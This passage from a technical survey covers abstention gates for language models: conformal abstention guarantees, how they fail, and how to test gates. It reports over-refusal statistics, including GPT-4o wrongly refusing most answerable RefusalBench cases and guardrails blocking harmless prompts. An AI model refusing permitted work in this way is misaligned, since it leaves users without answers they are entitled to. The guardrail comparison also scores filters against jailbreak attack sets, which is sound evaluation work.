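Limiting the error rate for each class of question doesn't determine how often a gate's objections are correct, because that also depends on how common flawed questions are. In the routing experiment described earlier, Wagner's gate led Llama-3.1-8B to challenge 42 percent of false premises and 14 percent of sound questions. The table applies those rates to 1,000 questions.

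| Flawed questions | Correct challenges | Mistaken challenges | Share of challenges that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 105 | 105 | 50% |
| 50 | 21 | 133 | 14% |

The gate is equally good in both rows, but when 5% of questions are flawed, only about one challenge in seven is correct. At that rate, the gate is worth using only if missing a false premise is more than about six times as harmful as a mistaken challenge (133/21 ≈ 6.3). A developer who tests on a balanced set of questions should recalculate the threshold for the mix of questions that real users send.

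### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, guarantee a different error rate with a single threshold. In one version, their system samples several answers, selects the one that agrees with the most others, and abstains if the number of matches is below λ. Given n labelled questions and a limit α, it uses the lowest λ for which

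(questions answered wrongly + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 labelled questions and a 5 percent limit, the threshold can allow at most nine wrong answers, because the calculation counts the next, unseen question as a tenth error out of 200. If the new question is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every ordering of the 200 questions is equally likely, the chance of answering it wrongly is at most 5 percent.

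This guarantee is weaker than Wagner's in one respect. It holds on average over all the labelled sets a developer might have drawn, so the threshold from a particular set can produce an error rate above the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe versions that hold with high probability, but these need a larger safety margin.

The limit also applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions. In the earlier example, 50 wrong answers to 1,000 questions would satisfy a 5 percent limit even though half of the released answers were wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the error rate among the answers given is more useful. The conformal rule can't be applied directly to that rate. It requires that a stricter threshold never increase the error being limited, which holds for the number of wrong answers but not for their share of the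 answers given. That share rises if the stricter threshold removes proportionally more correct answers than wrong ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead uses an upper confidence bound to limit the error rate among the answers given.

Wagner treats the threshold on answer confidence, which kept 31 percent of correct answers, as a form of conformal abstention. It kept so few because confidence is a weak score. The conformal method works with any score, so a developer could use the fused score instead and include unanswerable questions in the labelled set, counting every attempt to answer them as wrong. The resulting limit would cover wrong answers to answerable questions and attempts at unanswerable ones together, without showing how much each contributed.

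### What voids a guarantee

A change in users can void a guarantee even when the topic stays the same. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold to keep errors among answered science questions below 10 percent. They chose the threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. With Qwen3-4B, errors exceeded the limit in 47 percent of trials. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level eliminated these violations. Wagner's limits similarly hold when the proportion of unanswerable questions changes, as long as the questions within each class stay similar.

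Changing the model or its settings can do as much damage. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied a method that returns a set of answers meant to include the correct one 90 percent of the time. They changed only the numerical precision of eight small models and the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. On a difficult multiple-choice test, the share of sets containing the correct answer fell from 90 to 64 percent on average, and to 51 percent for the worst mismatches. A new prompt can have a similar effect. When Salem and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, the old threshold allowed an error rate of 20.3 percent instead of the permitted 10. A new threshold brought errors back within the limit but reduced the share of questions answered from 67 to 36 percent.

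Developers can also void a guarantee by choosing the threshold on the same data they use to certify it. *I-CALM* (2026) explains that a bound for one threshold no longer holds if that threshold was picked as the best of many. If 20 unsafe thresholds each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 64 percent of the time. Results for real thresholds aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but the problem remains. Salem and colleagues chose among 100 thresholds in this way, which may partly explain why errors exceeded their limit in 11 percent of trials, against a target of 5 percent, even when the question mix didn't change.

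Wagner avoided this by using separate data. A developer can instead divide the permitted chance of a mistake among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, a gate must then stop 37 unanswerable questions without a failure, up from 19. Another option is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first one that fails.

Thresholds rarely hold when applied to a completely different set of questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found that fixed thresholds missed their target in 14 of 16 such cases, all of them where the model's ordinary error rate already exceeded the limit. Chen and colleagues also report frequent failures for claim-level conformal factuality.

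### Limits that require heavy abstention

Some limits are out of reach unless the system withholds much of its output. Let μ be the error rate without a gate, α the limit on errors among released outputs, and a the share withheld. Even if every withheld output is wrong, μ can be at most α(1 − a) + a. Kotte uses this to show that

a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

In BouncerBench, 63.1 percent of the patches were wrong. A gate that allows at most 10 percent of released patches to be wrong would have to withhold at least 59 percent of all patches, even with a score that ranked them perfectly. Real scores rank some correct outputs below wrong ones, so a real gate has to withhold more. A developer can do this calculation before collecting data for a certificate, and may conclude that the system needs a better model first.

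The certificate requires labelled examples from the people who will use the system. To certify an error rate of at most 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, even a gate that makes no errors needs 29 released answers. Accordingly, Salem and colleagues found that with 25 examples from a new set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B could not answer any questions under the guarantee. It could answer 28 percent with 50 examples and 70 percent with 500.

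## How are gates tested?

To test a gate, a developer runs it on questions or outputs with known labels and counts its mistakes. A fair test needs:

- flawed and sound questions that differ in the flaw and in as little else as possible;
- labels from several people, with a report of how often they disagreed;
- separate counts of false blocks and false passes;
- a comparison with trivial gates, such as one that blocks everything.

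Trivial gates matter because a useless gate can score very well on a single measure. For example, a gate that blocks everything catches every flawed question.

### Wording clues in SelfAware

SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and cover different subjects, so Wagner's classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87 using only the words in each question.

The probes' scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware are therefore less impressive than they look. Hidden states also carry information about a question's words, so a probe can use the same clues, and its score should be compared with 0.87 rather than with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

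CREPE's sound and flawed questions come from the same Reddit forum and from consecutive periods. On these questions, the word-only classifier scored 0.59 and trained probes scored 0.69 to 0.73. The probes led the word-only classifier by about 0.1 on both sets, so most of their drop from 0.98 to 0.71 comes from the loss of wording clues.

SelfAware can also mislead a developer about which method to choose. Asking Gemma 2 2B whether it could answer each question correctly scored 0.88 on SelfAware but only 0.66 on CREPE.

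### Transfer tests with invented countries

A probe that has learned about answerability, not just vocabulary, should also work on questions that share no vocabulary with its training data. Wagner wrote ordinary factual questions about well-known countries, then put invented countries into the same templates. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on these questions, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Something other than wording transfers between the datasets, but much less than the original 0.98 suggests. Wagner ran this test on only one small model, Gemma 2 2B.

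The invented names in the country questions are also a clue, because they are unfamiliar. Answer confidence, which was close to useless on CREPE, reached 0.90 here because the model was less confident when it met an invented name. A probe might therefore score well by detecting unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help with the question about Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize.

Another of Wagner's tests asks about the capitals, official languages and currencies of real countries, including obscure ones that the models don't reliably know, such as the Comoros. Signals from inside the models identified the unknown items with AUROCs of 0.80 to 1.00, while answer confidence scored 0.42 to 0.55. However, the Comoros has a capital, Moroni, so the question is well-posed, and the test measures whether a gate can detect gaps in a model's knowledge, not flaws in a question.

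### Editing sound questions

The most direct way to match flawed and sound questions is to edit one into the other. Itai and colleagues had a language model mark the phrase that made each question answerable or unanswerable, then replaced or removed that phrase. For example, "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" becomes ambiguous without "2006". For all three causes of abstention, directions computed from these pairs changed a model's behaviour more than those computed from separately collected questions.

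Edited pairs can still contain clues to which version is sound. If the sound version always has an extra detail, a gate can learn that longer questions are sound. The *Casino Royale* pair has another problem, since the sound version gives away the year it asks about. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, so the flawed version is always shorter. A developer can check for such clues by running a word-only or length-only classifier on the finished pairs. Deleting an irrelevant sentence from some sound questions would make length less informative.

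The same approach works for evidence. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote three short passages for each of 959 multiple-choice questions. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, one passage gives the correct figure, another gives the 2016 figure, correctly dated, and the third states the 2016 figure as if it were for 2015. The two misleading passages support the same wrong answer, so any difference in their effect comes from the passages, not from the answer they support.

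The researchers tested six open models on questions that each model could answer without help, adding either a false passage or a true one about the wrong time, place, or entity. The true passage led the models to the wrong answer in 29.3 percent of cases, and the false passage did so in 75.4 percent. Adding the correct passage reduced these figures to 0.9 and 21.0 percent. With the false and correct passages together, the figure was 38.1 percent when the false passage came first and 3.9 percent when the correct one did, so a test that uses only one order could greatly understate or overstate the problem.

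*MISLEADQA* also shows why a test should report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. Telling the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved the errors caused by true but inapplicable ones, mainly because the models abstained more. Their accuracy fell even when they had the correct passage.

### Collecting and labelling real questions

Real questions contain the mistakes that people make, at roughly their natural frequency. CREPE's official test set has 3,004 questions, of which 751 have false presuppositions. But someone has to decide which questions are flawed, and Wagner notes that CREPE's labels are sometimes debatable.

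Kirichenko and colleagues found such problems when they reviewed existing collections. They rejected one set of search queries because questions were labeled unanswerable when the accompanying passage lacked the answer, although many could be answered without any passage. They also left out a set of questions whose answers change over time, because these typically had several answers rather than none.

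Some labels are correct only for a particular model. For questions about current events, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two dated versions of the FreshQA collection and labelled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed after the models' training data ended. A newer model may have been trained on the later answer, which would make the label wrong for it.

### Generating flaws with RefusalBench

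Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, generated flawed questions on a large scale. They began with 100 questions and supporting passages that all the leading models in their study could handle. Language models then altered the questions or passages using 176 written instructions, which covered six kinds of flaw:

- ambiguity;
- contradiction;
- missing information;
- false premises;
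- a mismatch in the level of detail;
- requests for opinions or predictions that facts can't settle.

Each kind has three levels of intensity. At the lowest, the passage contains a slight difficulty that a competent model should resolve, so the model should answer. At the other two, it should refuse and choose the right reason from a list. The low level is useful because it penalises a gate that stops every question that looks slightly unusual.

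The resulting set has 1,600 cases, spread evenly over the kinds and levels, so about a third are answerable. A system that refused everything would have perfect recall, a precision of two-thirds and an F1 score of 0.80 for detecting when to refuse. GPT-4o missed only 4.3 percent of the necessary refusals but wrongly refused more than 60 percent of the answerable cases. Its F1 score can therefore be no higher than about 0.85, barely better than refusing everything. The 60 percent figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4o would refuse ordinary questions, because the answerable cases all contain a deliberate difficulty.

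Muhamed and colleagues also measured how often models refused for the right reason. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did so in 73.0 percent of the cases that called for refusal. On a second set, which requires reading several documents, the best result was 47.4 percent. Models often labeled other flaws "missing information." This mistake wouldn't affect a gate that only blocks questions, but it would cause a system to ask the user for a detail when it should correct a false premise. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

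An advantage of generated questions is that a developer can produce new ones for each test, which prevents a model from scoring well by having memorised published answers. Muhamed and colleagues prove that with m new questions, the chance that a measured score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2 exp(−2mε²)

About 740 questions are therefore enough to measure a score to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. This calculation covers only sampling error. It assumes the generated questions resemble the ones the developer cares about, and Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that artificial flaws may not be as messy as those in real documents.

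A developer will usually need edited or generated questions to find which flaws a gate misses. They will also need real questions, because only those show how often the gate will make mistakes in use.

### When labels disagree

Raw agreement between labellers can be misleading when most questions have the same label. If two people each mark 90 percent of questions as sound at random, they will agree on 82 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

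κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for the two random labellers and 1 for perfect agreement.

In *RefusalBench*, language models checked one another's altered questions, and agreement between some pairs of checkers was as low as κ = 0.061. *RefusalBench* concludes that the models applied different standards. That is probably part of the explanation, but the models also approved most questions, which can make κ low even when two checkers usually agree. Only questions that every checker approved were kept. An expert then examined 180 of these from each of the two sets and accepted 93.1 and 88.3 percent, so roughly one in ten of the kept questions may still be faulty.

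*MISLEADQA* combined model and human review more cautiously. Two models flagged 266 questions with possible faults, and a person reviewed each one and removed 64. Two people then independently checked each of 150 questions from the final set, and both approved 149.

It is better to keep disputed questions in a test and report the score on them separately. Discarding them all makes the test cleaner but easier, because the questions people disagree on are often the hardest for a gate.

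### Deciding whether a reply counts as abstention

Testing a complete system also requires deciding whether each reply was an abstention. "I don't know" clearly is, but "There is no record of a third prize, though it was probably 1921" both questions the premise and gives an answer. Lim, Kim and colleagues handle mixed replies by having a model answer two questions, whether the reply abstains and whether it attempts an answer (*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, 2026). A single label would hide the false date in this example.

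Kirichenko and colleagues compared three language models as judges on replies that people had labelled.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

The accuracies are almost equal, but the judges make different mistakes. The smallest model recognises more of the true abstentions and also counts more ordinary answers as abstentions. Let a be the true abstention rate, R the judge's recall and F the share of ordinary answers it wrongly counts as abstentions. The judge will report a rate of

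aR + (1 − a)F

The table implies that F is about 9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 2 percent for GPT-4o. If a system abstains on 10 percent of flawed questions, the reported rate will be about 16 percent with Llama as the judge and 10 percent with GPT-4o. If the true rate is 50 percent, the reported rates will be about 46 and 40 percent. A developer who has measured R and F can correct a reported rate by subtracting F and dividing the result by R − F. The correction is rough here because the researchers labelled 300 replies and used half of them to tune the judge.

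The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, also receives the label for whether the system should abstain. The prompt describes this label as a possibly unreliable reference, but it could still make the judge more likely to classify a response as an abstention when the label calls for one, so withholding it is safer.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests AI agents, reports better agreement. Three people gave the same label to 91.5 percent of 200 responses, and the automatic judge differed from the majority on only four, all of which it labelled as abstentions. An early version of the judge did not recognise partial abstention, in which an agent refuses the problematic step but completes the safe ones.

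Programs that look for fixed phrases cost less to run than a judge, but they can give very different results. In Wagner's experiment with the challenge prompt, a phrase detector found that Llama-3.1-8B explicitly disputed 74 percent of false premises. An automatic comparison with reference corrections found a valid correction for only 47 percent. Both methods counted 39 percent of replies as successes, so the phrase detector missed some good corrections and accepted many doubtful ones.

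### Protection and usefulness

The trade-off between false passes and false blocks is easiest to see in tests of harm filters, which have a longer history. Kumar and colleagues tested 22 configurations of commercial filters, small classifiers and language models on five collections of attacks and five of harmless prompts, some of which resemble harmful ones. The table gives F1 scores for one collection of each kind.

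| Guardrail | Harmless prompts that look harmful (PHTest) | Attacks (WildJailbreak) | Delay on attacks, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.07 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.843 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.975 | 0.819 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 0.962 | 0.909 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple prompt | 0.963 | 0.778 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with reasoning | 0.821 | 0.895 | 1.86 |

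A test with only harmless prompts would have ranked Azure's filter first, even though it scored 0.010 on another collection of attacks. The filter looks perfect on the harmless prompts, but so would one that passed every prompt.

The "no free lunch" hypothesis is that reducing the risk from harmful outputs must make a system less useful or less convenient. Gemini's results fit this well, since reasoning raised its score on attacks by 0.117 and lowered its score on harmless prompts by 0.142. For GPT-4o, a detailed prompt raised the score on attacks by 0.090 and lowered the score on harmless prompts by only 0.013, though it added some delay. The size of the trade-off varies widely, and a comparison of existing products can't show that one is always necessary. The researchers define usefulness as the quality of the delivered answers, but they published only F1 scores and delays. They all worked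 for Enkrypt AI, whose filter offers one of the best combinations of accuracy and speed in the study.

*TRACE* (2026), a more recent test of 18 guard models, reports the two error rates separately for prompts, written reasoning and final responses. Some models blocked far too much safe content, others missed unsafe content far more often than they blocked safe content, and only a few were balanced. LlamaGuard-2 blocked too much and LlamaGuard-4 missed too much, so upgrading a guard can reverse its typical mistake.

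Tests of harm filters also include harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A filter described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4 percent of such requests. A gate for ill-posed questions needs similar test cases, in which a valid question appears to have a false premise. One example is a question about the third Nobel Prize of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has won three.

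People who deliberately try to get past a gate behave differently from honest users, so a gate's resistance to them needs its own testing.

### A test plan for a deployed gate

A test plan can start with a few fixed cases for each rule, including at least one that the gate should stop and a similar one that it should let through.

| Case | Gate | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" | Preflight | Stop and correct |
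| "When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" | Preflight | Pass |
| "When did the International Committee of the Red Cross win its third Nobel Prize?" | Preflight | Pass |
| "1911", in answer to the question about Curie's second prize | Postflight | Release |
| "1911", in answer to the question about her third prize | Postflight | Hold back |
| "She won only two", in answer to the question about her third prize | Postflight | Release |

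The two cases with "1911" expose a postflight gate that ignores the question. These tests take little time, so a developer can run them after every software change.

Fixed cases don't provide an error rate. To estimate one, the developer needs a random sample of real questions that weren't used to train the gate or choose its threshold. If 5 percent of questions are flawed, a sample of 2,000 will contain about 100 flawed ones. A gate that catches 80 of these has a true detection rate between about 71 and 87 percent. To narrow that range with less effort, the developer can collect extra flawed questions and then weight the results to match the real proportion. Different versions of the same question should be kept together in either the training set or the test set, as they were in Li and Gu's experiments. Otherwise the gate may recognise a test question because another version of it was in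 the training set.

Paraphrase checks test whether a gate's decision depends on the wording. The developer rewrites each question several times without changing its meaning, then counts the questions for which the gate decides correctly on every version. If a gate is right on 90 percent of wordings and its mistakes are independent, it will be right on all versions of a question that has five only 59 percent of the time. Someone should read at least a sample of the rewrites, because replacing one word can change whether a question has an answer.

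Once the gate is in use, auditors should read random samples of both blocked and passed questions, because the blocked ones alone can't show which flawed questions the gate missed. Suppose it blocks 1,000 of 10,000 questions in a month. Auditors read 200 from each group and find that 120 of the blocked questions and 4 of the passed ones were flawed. At those rates, the gate stopped about 600 flawed questions and missed about 180, so it caught about 77 percent of them. It also blocked about 400 sound questions, or about 4 percent of the sound ones.

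The estimate of 180 rests on only four questions, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 450. Auditors can find more missed flaws by also reading questions that scored just below the blocking threshold, but they should keep these separate from the random sample when calculating rates. For blocked questions, they can run the model privately and see whether it would have given a good answer.

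The developer should repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions, the gate or the document collection changes, because even small changes to a model can have large effects. Li and Gu trained Qwen3-1.7B on one problem for ten steps. Its overall accuracy, which counts both correct answers and justified abstentions, rose from 67.7 to 80.4 percent after four steps and then fell to 73.1 percent by the tenth. A test after the fourth step would therefore have overstated the accuracy of a model released after the tenth.
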